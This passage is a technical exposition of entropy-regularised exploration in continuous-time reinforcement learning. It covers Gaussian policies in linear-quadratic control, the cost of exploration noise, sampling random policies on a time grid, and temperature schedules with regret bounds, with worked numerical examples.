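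Suppose A = C = 0, B = 1, Q = R = 1 and ρ = 1. If D = 0, the equation for P is P² + P = 1, so P = 0.618, the gain is −0.618 and the variance is 0.5τ. This gain matches the discrete-time example only because ρ = 1, and it tends to −1 as ρ goes to zero. If D = 1, the equation becomes 2P² = 1, so P = 0.707, the gain is −0.414 and the variance is 0.293τ. Both equations also have a negative root, which can't give the value function because the costs are never negative.

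| Effect of the action on volatility, D | P | Gain K | Noise variance s² | Squared volatility that the noise adds to the state, D²s² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.618 | −0.618 | 0.500τ | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.643 | −0.554 | 0.431τ | 0.108τ |
| 1 | 0.707 | −0.414 | 0.293τ | 0.293τ |
| 2 | 0.839 | −0.193 | 0.115τ | 0.459τ |

Any action now adds noise to the state in proportion to the action's size, so a larger D makes the agent more cautious in both its mean action and its exploration noise.

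The scalar example in the earlier sections, dx = u dt + dW, had an outside shock dW. Adding such an independent shock to the state equation raises v by a constant and leaves P, K and s² unchanged.

The policy is Gaussian in each state, but the distribution of actions at a given time, taken over all possible states, generally is not. When D is not zero, the volatility depends on the state, so the state's distribution is not Gaussian either.

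### Why B'PB disappears

The discrete-time variance is τ/(2(R + B'PB)), while the continuous-time one has D²P in place of B'PB. Suppose the agent holds an action u for a time Δt. The effort costs Ru²Δt. The drift moves the state by BuΔt, and the quadratic cost-to-go charges B²Pu²Δt² for the square of that. The volatility moves the state by Du times a shock of variance Δt, which adds D²Pu²Δt on average. The bonus for the step is τΔt times the entropy. Dividing everything by Δt gives a variance of about

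τ / (2(R + D²P + B²PΔt)).

With Δt = 1, D = 0 and no discounting, this reduces to the discrete-time formula. As Δt shrinks, the B²P term vanishes and the D²P term stays. The drift still affects the mean action, because the agent applies that action in the same direction step after step. The noise varies in sign from draw to draw, so its effects through the drift cancel before they move the state far.

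Solving the discounted discrete-time problem exactly for shorter and shorter steps shows how quickly this happens in the example:

| Step length Δt | Gain, D = 0 | Noise variance, D = 0 | Noise variance, D = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.328 | 0.336τ | 0.248τ |
| 0.1 | −0.578 | 0.471τ | 0.284τ |
| 0.01 | −0.614 | 0.497τ | 0.292τ |
| Limit | −0.618 | 0.500τ | 0.293τ |

This agrees with a more general expansion by Zhao, Tang and Yao (2023), in *Policy Optimization for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent plays u for a time Δt and then returns to its policy, the value from state x is

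V(x) + [H(x,u) − ρV(x)] Δt

plus smaller terms, where H contains the drift multiplied by the slope of V and the squared volatility multiplied by its curvature. The expansion also shows that all actions have nearly the same value when Δt is small. An agent that kept a bonus of τ per step, instead of τΔt, would therefore add more and more noise as its steps got shorter. In the example with D = 0, τ = 0.1 and Δt = 0.01, its noise variance would be about 5 instead of 0.05. A temperature that works at one step length is wrong at another unless the agent rescales it.

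### What the noise costs

From the formula for H, missing the best action by e costs (R + D²P)e² per unit of time. The optimal noise has variance τ/(2(R + D²P)), so it costs τ/2 per unit of time, the same as in a discrete-time step. Discounting turns a constant rate into a total by dividing it by ρ, which gives the cost theorem of Wang and colleagues: the expected ordinary cost of the exploring agent exceeds the classical optimum by exactly

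τ/(2ρ)

from every starting state. They compare a smaller discount rate with a longer planning horizon, over which the agent pays for the noise for longer.

For x = 2 and τ = 0.1, the classical optimum in the example is 2.472 if D = 0 and 2.828 if D = 1, and the exploring agent's objective value is 0.05 higher in both cases. The whole increase comes from the effort of the noise when D = 0, while for D = 1 the effort accounts for 0.029 and the extra volatility of the state for 0.021.

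Wang and colleagues stress that the exploration cost depends only on τ and ρ, which the agent chooses, and not on the unknown system. This is fully true when D = 0, because the agent then needs to know only R to set the variance τ/(2R), and the noise never reaches the exploratory state, so the cost is τ/(2ρ) even if the agent has the wrong gain. When D is not zero, the agent also needs to know D and P to set the variance. In the case D = 1, an agent that ignored the noise's effect on volatility and used a variance of 0.5τ would have an exploration cost 71% higher than the theorem predicts.

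The same comparison links the two problems in general. Wang and colleagues prove that the exploratory problem has a quadratic value function with coefficient P if and only if the classical problem has one with the same coefficient. The classical optimal action is then the mean of the exploratory policy, and the two value functions differ by the constant

(τ/(2ρ)) (1 − ln(2πe s²)).

The hard part of the proof is showing that if the state grows too fast in one problem, it also does in the other. Adding the entropy bonus can't make a solvable linear-quadratic problem unsolvable, and the exploratory solution follows directly from the classical one.

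As τ falls to zero, the Gaussian narrows to a point at the classical action and the constant goes to zero. The figures below are for D = 0 and ρ = 1.

| Temperature τ | Extra ordinary cost | Gap between the two value functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0029 |

The gap is of order τ ln(1/τ), while the extra cost is proportional to τ. The gap closes more slowly because it includes the entropy, which tends to minus infinity as the policy narrows. The middle column is the relevant one when the objective is ordinary cost.

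As in discrete time, a fixed τ gives linear regret when there is no discounting, so a learning agent has to lower τ over time (see the section on schedules).

### Do actions that move the volatility need less exploration?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the term D²P that actions that affect volatility reduce the need for exploration. They reason that wide exploration is costly, and that the agent can cover an equally broad area of the state space through D with less noise in its actions. In the February 2019 draft, they went further and wrote that a more random environment offers more opportunities to learn and is therefore less costly for learning. The published abstract omits this claim.

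The first table of this section supports the point about covering the state space. With D = 0 the noise doesn't spread the exploratory state, and with D = 1 it adds 0.293τ to the squared volatility. The paper's own theorem contradicts the claim about cost, because at a given temperature the exploration cost is τ/(2ρ) whatever D is, while a larger D narrows the policy.

The optimal variance falls with D only because volatility raises the expected cost when the cost-to-go is curved, not because the agent needs less noise to learn. The case Q = 0, which Wang and colleagues solve separately, shows this. The state no longer matters, so the value function is flat, P is zero, and the optimal variance is τ/(2R) for every D. The action still moves the volatility exactly as before, and the agent would learn exactly as much from each action, but the noise does not shrink as D grows.

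Calculating the information directly gives the opposite of their reading, at least for the drift. Suppose the example also has an independent shock of unit volatility, τ = 0.1, and the system is at x = 0, where the baseline action is zero. The agent wants to learn B, the effect of its action on the drift. A draw ε, held for Δt, shifts the expected change of the state by BεΔt, against shocks of variance (1 + D²ε²)Δt. The information about B per unit of time is therefore the average of ε²/(1 + D²ε²), which is 0.05 when D = 0 and 0.027 when D = 1. With D = 1 the agent learns B about half as fast for the same exploration cost, partly because it adds less noise to its actions and partly because those actions increase the variance of the shocks.

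The size of D is much easier to learn. Each squared change of the state is a measurement of the squared volatility, so an agent can collect as many measurements as it likes in a fixed time by observing the state at finer intervals. The learning opportunities in the 2019 draft would be real if D were the only unknown, but the gain also depends on B, which is part of the drift, and drifts are hard to estimate from short records.

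### When actions cost nothing

The term D²P can also limit the variance by itself, without R. *Data-Driven Exploration* (Huang and Zhou, 2025) studies problems with one state variable and no cost on the action (R = 0). If the action affected only the drift, the agent would want an infinitely large one, but a larger action also makes the state more volatile, so the agent limits its size. The optimal policy is still Gaussian, with variance τ/(2D²P) for a single action and a single shock. Setting R = 0 and D = 1 in the example gives P = 0.5, a gain of −1 and a variance of τ.

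Their problem ends at a fixed time, so P changes as the end approaches, and the variance changes with it. The mean does not depend on P, because P cancels from the gain when the state is one-dimensional. They rely on this to learn a single fixed gain, and they leave the case of several state variables open.

### Convergence beyond the linear-quadratic problem

Outside the linear-quadratic case, the exploratory equation rarely has an explicit solution, and Wang and colleagues derived it only informally. In *Exploratory HJB equations and their convergence*, Tang, Zhang and Zhou (2021) prove that, for a broad class of problems, the equation has a unique solution among functions that grow more slowly than a quadratic. They also prove that this solution converges to the classical value function, uniformly on every bounded region, as the temperature τ goes to zero. They assume that the volatility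 stays between two positive bounds, that the reward grows more slowly than the square of the state, and that the drift also grows at a limited rate. These assumptions rule out the linear-quadratic problem, where the value function is quadratic, but the explicit solution covers that case.

Their main application is simulated annealing, an optimisation method that looks for the minimum of a function by moving downhill while adding random noise. The action u is the strength of that noise, between a small number a and 1. The classical optimum always picks one of the two extremes, depending on the sign of g, the sum of the second derivatives of the value function, which makes it very sensitive to errors. With the entropy bonus, the density of the action is proportional to exp(−gu/τ) on the interval from a to 1, so the policy changes smoothly with g instead of jumping between the extremes. For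 example, with a = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the average action is 0.2 when g = 1, every strength is equally likely when g = 0, and the average is 0.9 when g = −1.

For this problem, Tang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two value functions is at most of order τ ln(1/τ), the same order as in the linear-quadratic case. They note that the randomisation here smooths the control, since the problem comes from optimisation, where the agent knows f and has no system to learn.

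*Continuous-time reinforcement learning for optimal switching over multiple regimes* (2025) proves convergence for problems in which the agent decides when to switch between several modes of operation and incurs a penalty for each switch. Jiao and colleagues' method alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and moving the policy towards the Gibbs density for that estimate, and neither step is exact. For a finite horizon and actions that don't affect the volatility, they bound how far the final policy's regularised cost can exceed the optimum. The bound gives an explicit weight to the errors of each round, and the excess goes to zero when both kinds of error do.

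### When the optimum is Gaussian

As in discrete time, the Gibbs policy is Gaussian when the exponent is quadratic in an unrestricted action. For this it is enough that the drift and the volatility are linear in the action and the cost is quadratic in it. The dependence on the state can be nonlinear, as Wang and colleagues note. If the weight on u² is R(x) and the volatility is C(x) + D(x)u, the variance is

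τ / (2R(x) + D(x)²v''(x)).

In the linear-quadratic problem, v'' is the constant 2P, so the variance is the same in every state. In general the variance and entropy change with the state, so the bonus can shift the mean action for the reason given in the previous section. Wang and colleagues leave precise results for this wider class to later research. But if D = 0 and R is constant, the variance is τ/(2R) everywhere, the bonus adds only a constant to v, and the mean is the classical optimal action even if the dynamics are nonlinear in the state.

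The denominator can also become negative when the cost-to-go bends downwards so strongly that extra volatility reduces the expected cost. This may happen where costs level off far from the target. The density then has an infinite integral, and the problem has no Gaussian solution. With R = D = 1, this happens when v'' is −2 or lower.

Restrictions on the action change the family of distributions. *Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Regime-Switching Stochastic Control* derives the optimum in a number of such cases:

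- If the action must be non-negative and H is linear in it, the policy is exponential. With H = u and τ = 0.1, the classical action is 0 and the average random action is 0.1.
- If H contains a logarithm as well as a linear term, as in problems where a person decides how much to consume, the policy follows a Gamma distribution. With H = u − ln u and τ = 0.1, the most likely action is 1, which is the classical choice, but the mean is 1.1.
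- If the action is a fraction between 0 and 1 and H contains the logarithms of the fraction and of its remainder, the policy follows a Beta distribution. A higher temperature pulls its mean towards one half and leaves its peak where it was.

In these problems, an agent that drops the noise after training should play the most likely action rather than the average. The two coincide for a Gaussian, so the earlier sections did not need this distinction. The most likely action has the same form as the classical action, but its coefficients depend on the regularised value function. Knowing the distribution's family helps learning a little. In ten paired runs on a consumption and investment problem, fixing one known parameter of the Gamma distribution cut the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy by 12.6% on average.

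Wang and colleagues wrote that nobody had derived Gaussian exploration from the objective itself in discrete time. The derivation in the previous section does this, and it works because the exponent is quadratic in the action, as in continuous time. Continuous time changes the size of the noise and widens the class of problems for which Gaussian exploration is optimal. In discrete time, the cost-to-go of the next state must also be quadratic. Over a very short step, only its slope and curvature at the current state matter, so it doesn't have to be quadratic.

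### Gaussian noise without an entropy bonus

An agent can also fix the variance in advance and optimise only the mean. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Image AID via continuous-time reinforcement learning*, do this to fill in missing parts of images. They leave a trained image generator unchanged and learn a small correction that steers its output towards the visible pixels. This correction is the action, and it enters only the drift. The objective penalises it by (β/2)‖u‖² per unit of time, in addition to a penalty on the final image, and has no entropy term. During training they draw the action from a Gaussian whose d components each have variance 2λ/(βd).

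The noise adds (β/2) × d × 2λ/(βd) = λ per unit of time to the expected control penalty, whatever the mean is. It enters only through the drift, so it averages out of the exploratory dynamics. The randomised problem therefore differs from the deterministic one by a known amount. Huang and Zhou prove that a Gaussian policy of this form is optimal if and only if its mean is the deterministic optimum, so they train with noise and use the mean afterwards.

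The policy-gradient update needs the noise, because without it the drawn action always equals the mean. In the notation of this section R = β/2, so the noise variance, which is fixed by hand, equals τ/(2R) at a temperature of τ = 2λ/d. An entropy bonus at that temperature would have produced the same Gaussian. The bonus matters only if the agent can also change the variance.

The result assumes that the action does not affect volatility. If it did, the noise would add ½D²s²v''(x) to the cost rate. This term depends on the state unless v is quadratic, and the best mean could shift.

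### What the derivation assumes

All of these derivations treat b, σ and c as known. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that knows them doesn't need to explore, and that without the entropy term its policy would collapse to the classical rule. They add the term to represent the agent's uncertainty about the model, but, as in discrete time, the bonus doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. They also warn that entropy regularisation is only one way to generate exploration and that it fails on some very simple problems. One is the combination lock, where the agent is rewarded only if it finds a particular sequence of actions.

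The solution gives a learning agent the form of the policy, so Wang and colleagues suggest learning only the three parameters of N(θ₁x + θ₂, φ) instead of training a general neural network for the mean and variance. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) uses this family in its linear-quadratic test, where the optimal variance is the temperature divided by the weight on the action and does not depend on how the action affects the drift. Huang and Zhou (2025) learn the policy and value function directly, without estimating the system's coefficients, partly because some drifts, such as the average return of a stock, are impossible to estimate accurately over a short period.

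An agent can't estimate A and B separately from the averaged equation. With D = 0, the exploratory state depends on them only through A + BK, which a linear rule reveals without any noise. To separate them, the agent has to record its individual draws. With shocks of unit volatility, the draws provide information about B at a rate of s² per unit of time, so the variance of the estimate of B is 1/S, as in discrete time, with S now the integral of s². At τ = 0.1, where s² = 0.05, reducing the standard error of B to 0.1 takes 2,000 units of time.

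Each unit of S now adds a penalty of R = 1 for extra effort. In the discrete-time example the penalty was 2.618, because each perturbation also displaced the next state. An agent that can change its action very quickly therefore gets the same information for about 38% of the penalty, provided that its equipment can follow such rapid changes.

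## Carrying out a random policy on a time grid

The exploratory dynamics describe the average over many copies of a system, each with its own random action. A real agent has one system and applies one action at a time, so it has to decide how often to draw a new action. Drawing at every instant is mathematically impossible, and drawing once for a whole episode usually gives a different cost from the one the exploratory dynamics predict. Drawing at the points of a time grid approximates the exploratory dynamics, with an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer.

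### Noise at every instant

If an agent played Kx + sξ(t), with an independent standard normal draw ξ(t) at each time t, the draws would affect the state through the integral of ξ over time, which doesn't exist. If it did, its mean square would be the double integral of E[ξ(r)ξ(t)]. That expectation is 1 where r = t and 0 elsewhere, and the line r = t has no area, so the mean square would be zero. The integral over every interval would then be zero, so ξ would be zero at almost all times, which contradicts its variance of 1. Szpruch and colleagues cite a stronger result, that almost every path of such a process is non-measurable, meaning too irregular for a time integral to be defined.

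Mathematicians can get around this by assigning a length to more sets of times than usual, so that the integral exists. In *On the Grid-Sampling Limit SDE*, Bender and Thuan (2024) apply this idea to a system whose action affects only the drift. (An SDE is a stochastic differential equation.) With dx = u dt + σ dW and a standard normal policy, an exact version of the law of large numbers makes the integral of the draws equal to its mean, which is zero. The state is then x(0) + σW(t), as if the agent had done nothing. In general, the solution coincides, path by path, with the exploratory dynamics. The solution therefore can't describe how a system responds to the actions an agent actually draws.

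### One draw for a whole episode

Szpruch and colleagues use a small example to show why the agent also can't draw once and keep the result. The system dx = u dt + σ dW starts at zero, runs for one unit of time, and has u² as its only cost. The policy is N(Kx, s²). Under the exploratory dynamics, the noise adds s² to the expected cost.

Now let the agent draw one ε and add it to Kx for the whole episode. The draw pushes the state steadily in one direction, by ε(e^(Kt) − 1)/K after time t, and the feedback responds to that push. Together, the draw and the response contribute εe^(Kt) to the action. Squaring, averaging and integrating this over the episode gives s²(e^(2K) − 1)/(2K), which exceeds s² by

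s² (e^(2K) − 2K − 1)/(2K).

At K = 1 the excess is 2.19s², more than three times what the exploratory dynamics predict. Averaging over more episodes does not remove the difference. The derivation of the exploratory dynamics from many copies of the system avoids this problem because each copy keeps its action only for a short time.

The excess is negative if K is negative, because the feedback then counteracts the draw and reduces the effort. At K = −0.618 it is −0.43s². The discrepancy disappears if the gain is optimal and the action doesn't affect the volatility, because missing the best action by ε then adds Rε² per unit of time to the total cost, whether ε changes or not. In the discounted example of the previous section, where Q = R = ρ = 1 and K = −0.618, one draw kept forever adds 0.447s² of effort and 0.553s² of state cost, which sum to s², as under the exploratory dynamics. A learning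 agent can't count on this, because it doesn't yet know the optimal gain.

With a single draw, the amount of information in an episode also depends on chance. In about 8% of episodes, ε is within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, and those episodes provide almost no information about the effect of the action.

### Independent draws on a grid

Szpruch and colleagues address this by dividing the episode into steps, drawing an independent normal number at the start of each step, and keeping it until the next. The feedback Kx continues to follow the state during the step, so only the noise is constant.

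In their analysis, apart from terms that average to zero, the gap between the actual cost and the exploratory cost is a double integral over pairs of times. Each pair is weighted by s² and by the correlation of the noise at the two times. With one draw per episode, every pair is perfectly correlated, but on a grid with step Δt, only pairs within the same step are correlated. These pairs cover an area proportional to Δt, so the expected error is at most a constant times s²Δt.

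In the example with K = 1, the expected excess falls from 2.19s² for one draw to 0.211s² for ten draws and 0.021s² for a hundred. The error is first order in the step size, so halving the step roughly halves it.

In a single episode the cost also depends on the agent's random draws. With a hundred draws in the example, this variation has a standard deviation of about 0.14s², several times the average error. It shrinks only as √Δt, because it comes from a sum of independent terms. Szpruch and colleagues prove a matching high-probability bound of order √Δt · s(1 + s). An agent can thus get close to the exploratory cost within one episode by drawing often enough.

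Both bounds also shrink with the noise, so an agent that reduces s over time doesn't need an ever finer grid. The regret theorem of Szpruch and colleagues, which the next section covers, requires only that the time step stay below a fixed constant.

### What a shorter step does to the price of noise

An agent that also keeps its feedback fixed between grid times pays slightly more. Take dx = u dt + dW with cost rate x² + u² and no discounting, and let the agent hold its whole action for Δt. If it pays the state cost at the grid times, the Riccati equation becomes P² = 1 + PΔt, which gives the golden ratio at Δt = 1 and P = 1 in the limit. Noise of variance s² then costs

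(R + B²PΔt) s²

per unit of time, which is the 2.618s² of the discrete-time example at Δt = 1 and tends to Rs² as the drift's contribution vanishes.

The draws still provide information about B at a rate of s² per unit of time, whatever the step. Shortening the step from Δt = 1 to 0.1 reduces the performance loss per unit of information from 2.618 to 1.105, but even shorter steps cannot bring it below 1.

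With white noise of fixed intensity c, the agent instead generates its own Brownian motion, divides each increment by Δt and adds the result to its action. Each draw then has variance c²/Δt, which grows as the steps get shorter. The table compares the two methods for s² = c² = 0.05.

| Step Δt | Cost of grid noise | Information from grid noise | Cost of white noise | Information from white noise |
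| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.05 | 0.131 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.553 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.05 | 5.05 | 5 |
| Limit | 0.050 | 0.05 | unbounded | unbounded |

All figures are per unit of time. At any given step length, white noise yields as much information per unit of exploration cost as grid noise, but it may yield far more information than the agent needs. With the intensity fixed, the exploration cost rises about fourfold when the step falls from 1 to 0.1, and about ninefold when it falls from 0.1 to 0.01. White noise also adds c² per unit of time to the variance of the state at every step length, while grid noise adds s²Δt, which vanishes as the step shrinks.

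Szpruch and colleagues relate the two by noting that grid noise is white noise with intensity s√Δt. An earlier method kept the intensity fixed, so it had to subtract a term proportional to the number of steps from the cost to keep the cost finite.

### How close the sampled state comes to the average

The results so far concern quadratic costs and Gaussian policies. Jia, Ouyang and Zhang (2025), in *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, treat general systems and general random policies. In their setting, the agent draws an action at each grid time and holds the whole action, including its feedback part, fixed until the next grid time. They call the resulting state equation the sampled dynamics.

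Their first result is that, for smooth systems and smooth functions, the weak error is of first order in Δt. The weak error is the difference between the averages of some function of the state under the two equations. The proof follows the expected final value of the function from one grid time to the next. At the start of a step, averaging over the fresh draw turns the random drift and volatility into those of the exploratory dynamics, for which the expected value doesn't change. Changes within the step cause an error of order Δt², which adds up to order Δt over T/Δt steps.

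In the scalar example with K = −1 and s² = 0.05, the variance of the exploratory state settles to 0.5. The variance of the sampled state is 1.05 at Δt = 1, 0.529 at Δt = 0.1 and 0.503 at Δt = 0.01. Without exploration noise, the variance at Δt = 0.1 would still be 0.526, so most of the error comes from holding the feedback constant between grid points rather than from the random draws.

The guaranteed convergence is slower for rougher systems. If the drift and squared volatility are only Hölder continuous in the state with exponent 1/2, the guaranteed order drops from 1 to 1/4, and the agent needs sixteen times as many draws to halve the error bound. If they have one derivative, and that derivative is Hölder continuous with exponent 1/2, the order is 2/3. These rates require bounded coefficients and a volatility that never vanishes.

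Jia and colleagues also fix the agent's draws and average only over the system's shocks. With high probability, the error is then of order √Δt, as for the linear-quadratic cost, or shrinks more slowly if the weak order is below 1/2.

When the action doesn't affect the volatility, the two states are also close path by path. If both equations receive the same shocks, the largest gap between the states over an episode is of order √Δt. For example, without feedback, the gap after one unit of time is the sum of the agent's random pushes, and this sum has standard deviation s√Δt. For s² = 0.05, that is 0.071 at Δt = 0.1 and 0.022 at Δt = 0.01. Here the law of large numbers applies over time within a single run, whereas the original derivation applied it across many copies.

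### When the action moves the volatility

Path-by-path convergence fails if the action changes the volatility. In the earlier example, the agent plays +1 or −1 with equal probability in dx = u dW, and the exploratory equation is dX = dW. The sampled state is also a Brownian motion, because flipping the sign of a symmetric shock doesn't change its distribution, so the two distributions agree exactly at every step length. But the paths differ because the sampled state moves with W while the agent plays +1 and opposite to W while it plays −1. The mean squared distance between the paths is 2t after time t, however short the steps. Jia and colleagues give a general example with the same gap for any policy of this kind that is truly random.

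Bender and Thuan (2024), in *A Random Measure Approach to Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Time*, found an equation that describes the limit more completely. They move the agent's draws out of the drift and volatility and into the driving noise. In the example, this amounts to sorting the shocks by action. Let W₊ be the sum of the shocks that arrived while the action was +1, and W₋ the sum of those that arrived while it was −1. The system's noise is W₊ + W₋ and the sampled state is W₊ − W₋. As the steps shrink, W₊ and W₋ become independent Brownian motions, each with variance t/2. In the limit, the state is therefore independent of the system's noise, whereas the exploratory equation makes the two identical.

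For a general policy, the driving noise in this grid-sampling limit is a white noise spread over both time and the random number that selects the action. If the volatility is linear in the action and the policy is N(Kx, s²), it reduces to two independent Brownian motions:

dX = (A + BK)X dt + (C + DK)X dW₁ + Ds dW₂.

The exploratory equation has a single Brownian motion, and its diffusion coefficient is the square root of the summed variances. Both equations give the state the same distribution, so they have the same expected cost and the same optimal policy. Bender and Thuan call the choice between them a matter of taste when there is only one policy.

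The two equations give different correlations between the outcomes of two policies. Suppose again that dx = u dW, and that the policies N(0, 1) and N(1, 0.01) are run on the same system shocks and the same random numbers. On a fine grid the two final states have a correlation of about 0.1, as they do in the grid-sampling limit. In the exploratory equation the correlation is 1, because both states are multiples of one Brownian motion. Simulating the exploratory equation to compare two policies on common shocks would therefore give the wrong variance for the difference between their final states.

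Drifts are hard to estimate from short records, as the previous section noted, but Szpruch and colleagues point out an exception when the volatility depends on the action. Suppose the volatility is Cx + Du + σ̄, with D and σ̄ not zero. An agent that observes the state continuously can find C, D and σ̄ within a few episodes from the size of the state's fluctuations. It can then play u = −(Cx + σ̄)/D, which makes the volatility zero. The state now moves without noise, and a single episode is generally enough to determine the drift coefficients A and B exactly. If C is not zero, an agent on a time grid can do this only approximately, because its action cancels the volatility at the grid time and the noise returns as the state moves.

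### Learning from the sampled path

The difference between the exploratory and the sampled state matters most for learning algorithms, which need data that the agent can observe. The exploratory state is an average and contains no record of individual draws. In earlier papers, Jia and Zhou therefore wrote their continuous-time algorithms using a separate "sample" equation, with an independent random number for each instant. As shown at the start of this section, that equation has no proper meaning as a response to random actions. The practical versions of the algorithms already ran on a grid, so the flaw was in their justification.

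Jia and colleagues justify carrying out a random policy on a grid by studying two learning methods. Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of a policy by comparing the predicted value at successive times with the reward received in between, and the policy gradient multiplies the score of each draw by the same difference. In both cases the error in the average of the estimate is of first order in Δt, and the variance stays bounded as the steps shrink. The variance stays bounded because, although the number of scores grows as 1/Δt, each multiplies a change in value whose variance is proportional to Δt. An estimator that multiplied every score by the whole later reward would have a variance that grows as 1/Δt.

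The bound still depends on the policy's own noise, since scores grow as s falls (see the section on learning from perturbations). Jia and colleagues obtain the same first-order error for a risk-sensitive method that adds a penalty on squared changes in value. They leave open whether complete algorithms that learn the value and the policy together converge.

Bender and Thuan derive the update in Jia and Zhou's temporal-difference algorithm in a different way. They write the ideal update along the grid-sampling limit, which can't be observed, and then use the joint convergence of the state and its driving noise to replace the unobservable terms with quantities from the sampled path. This argument would fail for the exploratory equation, because there the state and the noise don't converge together. The joint convergence rests on known stability results, and Bender and Thuan leave a detailed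 proof for systems with jumps to later work.

### Learning a policy from observations at discrete times

An agent that records its system only at grid times can also ignore continuous time altogether and solve a discrete-time problem. Pham and colleagues ask how much it loses when the resulting policy runs on the continuous system. For N action dimensions, a bounded action set and a volatility that the action doesn't affect, the loss is at most a constant times

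τ|ln τ| + τ^(−N) Δt|ln Δt|.

The first term comes from entropy regularisation and the second from the time grid. The underlying error bound for a fixed policy is nearly first order in Δt, but it is proportional to the maximum of the policy's density. Lowering the temperature concentrates the policy and raises that maximum.

Minimising the bound gives τ = Δt^(1/(N+1)), up to logarithmic factors. With a one-dimensional action and Δt = 0.01, the temperature should be about 0.1. For a robot arm with seven joints, it should be about 0.56, and halving the bound would require time steps 256 times shorter.

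Pham and colleagues present this schedule as optimal only if the bound is sharp, and it probably isn't in the linear-quadratic problem. That problem lies outside their assumptions, but it shows that a low temperature need not increase the grid error. In the undiscounted scalar example with Δt = 0.1, the discrete-time problem gives a gain of −0.951 instead of −1 at every temperature. Using that gain in continuous time raises the average cost by 0.00125, about 0.1%. With Δt = 1, the gain is −0.618 and the cost rises by 12%.

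In this calculation, the agent knew the transitions over each step exactly and still got the wrong gain for continuous time. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* gives this as the reason for not reducing the problem to a discrete-time one. It instead uses PhiBE, which builds an approximate continuous-time equation from the recorded transitions and then learns the value and the policy from it. In its simplest form, PhiBE estimates the drift as the average change of the state over a step, divided by Δt.

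A scalar calculation shows why this can work well even with long steps. If the true drift is Ax + Bu and the agent holds u fixed during each step, the average change divided by Δt is (Ax + Bu) multiplied by (e^(AΔt) − 1)/(AΔt). The estimates of A and B are therefore wrong by the same factor. The optimal undiscounted gain, −(A + √(A² + B²Q/R))/B, doesn't change when A and B are multiplied by the same positive number, so the agent recovers the exact continuous-time gain. This agrees with an earlier theorem for the undiscounted linear-quadratic problem, which the paper cites. With a discount rate, the factor no longer cancels completely.

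For general nonlinear systems, the paper bounds the distance from the regularised optimum after repeated policy updates. The distance shrinks geometrically until it reaches a level determined by the errors in the estimated values and in the fit of the policy. Observing the system only at discrete times contributes to the error in the estimated values.

Which gain to target depends on how the agent will act afterwards. An agent that observes slowly but acts through a fast feedback loop should use the continuous-time gain, and one that holds each action until its next observation should use the discrete-time gain. In the scalar example, if the agent can respond only once per unit of time, the continuous-time gain of −1 gives a cost of 2.000, while the discrete-time gain of −0.618 gives 1.618.

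## Temperature schedules and noise that adapts to the data

An agent with a fixed temperature explores as much in its ten-thousandth episode as in its tenth, because the entropy of its policy doesn't depend on what it has learned. The simplest fix is to lower the temperature on a schedule chosen in advance. An agent can also adjust the noise based on the data it collects or on its remaining uncertainty about the system.

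### A timetable chosen in advance

Szpruch and colleagues study an agent that controls dx = (Ax + Bu) dt + σ dW over repeated episodes of the same length. It knows the costs and the volatility, but not A and B. After each episode it does three things:

1. It updates a Gaussian posterior over (A, B) and takes the posterior mean as its estimate. If the estimate falls outside a bounded set that the agent knows to contain the true values, it moves the estimate back inside.
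2. It chooses a temperature τ_m and solves the entropy-regularised problem for the estimated system.
3. It plays the resulting Gaussian policy, whose variance is τ_m/(2R), on a time grid in the next episode.

With τ_m = τ₀ m^(−1/2) ln(m+1), the expected regret over N episodes is at most a constant times √N ln N.

The proof splits each episode's regret into two parts. The first is the extra cost of playing the noisy policy instead of its mean rule, which is proportional to the noise variance. The second is the cost of the mean rule minus the optimal cost, which is at most proportional to the squared error in the estimates of A and B. That squared error is at most about ln m divided by the summed noise variance, which is of order √m ln m by episode m. The logarithms cancel, so the squared error falls as m^(−1/2) and adds up to order √N over N episodes. The noise variance adds up to order √N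 ln N, which is larger.

The schedule is therefore the m^(−1/2) balance from discrete time with an extra logarithm. The proof needs the logarithm because the information the agent collects fluctuates around its expected value, and the bound on these fluctuations is of order √(m ln m). If the noise variance fell as m^(−1/2) alone, it would contribute information of order √m, and the bound could not rule out fluctuations large enough to cancel it.

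The scalar example shows how much regret the logarithm adds. The system is dx = u dt + dW with Q = R = 1 and no discounting, and each unit of time counts as one episode. The optimal gain is −1 and the state variance is 0.5. An error of δ in the hidden direction shifts the gain by δ and adds 0.5δ² to the regret per unit of time, while noise of variance s² adds s². The best schedule without a logarithm is τ_m = m^(−1/2), with a regret of about 2√N, or 200 over 10,000 episodes. Adding the factor ln(m+1) raises the regret to about 750, nearly all of it from the noise. With τ₀ = 0.18 instead of 1, the total falls to about 260. The logarithm therefore adds little regret if the agent also picks a good τ₀, but the best τ₀ depends on the system.

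An earlier algorithm, which Szpruch and colleagues cite, alternates between phases of exploration and exploitation, with deterministic policies in both, and its regret has the same order. A random policy explores and exploits in every episode, which removes the need to schedule the phases but makes the analysis harder. The theorem covers only the average regret. A guarantee that holds with a given probability would require a schedule that depends on that probability.

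### Penalising change from the last policy

The second algorithm of Szpruch and colleagues replaces the entropy bonus with the penalty on change from the previous policy, introduced in the section on discrete time. The precision grows by 2R/τ_m after each episode, so the variance falls too fast if the weight τ_m is constant. In the scalar example, with a constant weight of 1 and an initial variance of 1, the noise variances over 10,000 episodes add up to only about 5.6, which leaves the standard error of B at about 0.42.

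The weight on the penalty therefore has to grow. With τ_m = τ₀ √m ln(m+1), each episode adds less precision than the one before, and the variance falls as m^(−1/2) ln(m+1). This is the same order as with the bonus, even though the weight on the bonus goes to zero and the weight on the penalty goes to infinity. In the example with τ₀ = 1, the standard error of B after 10,000 episodes is about 0.07.

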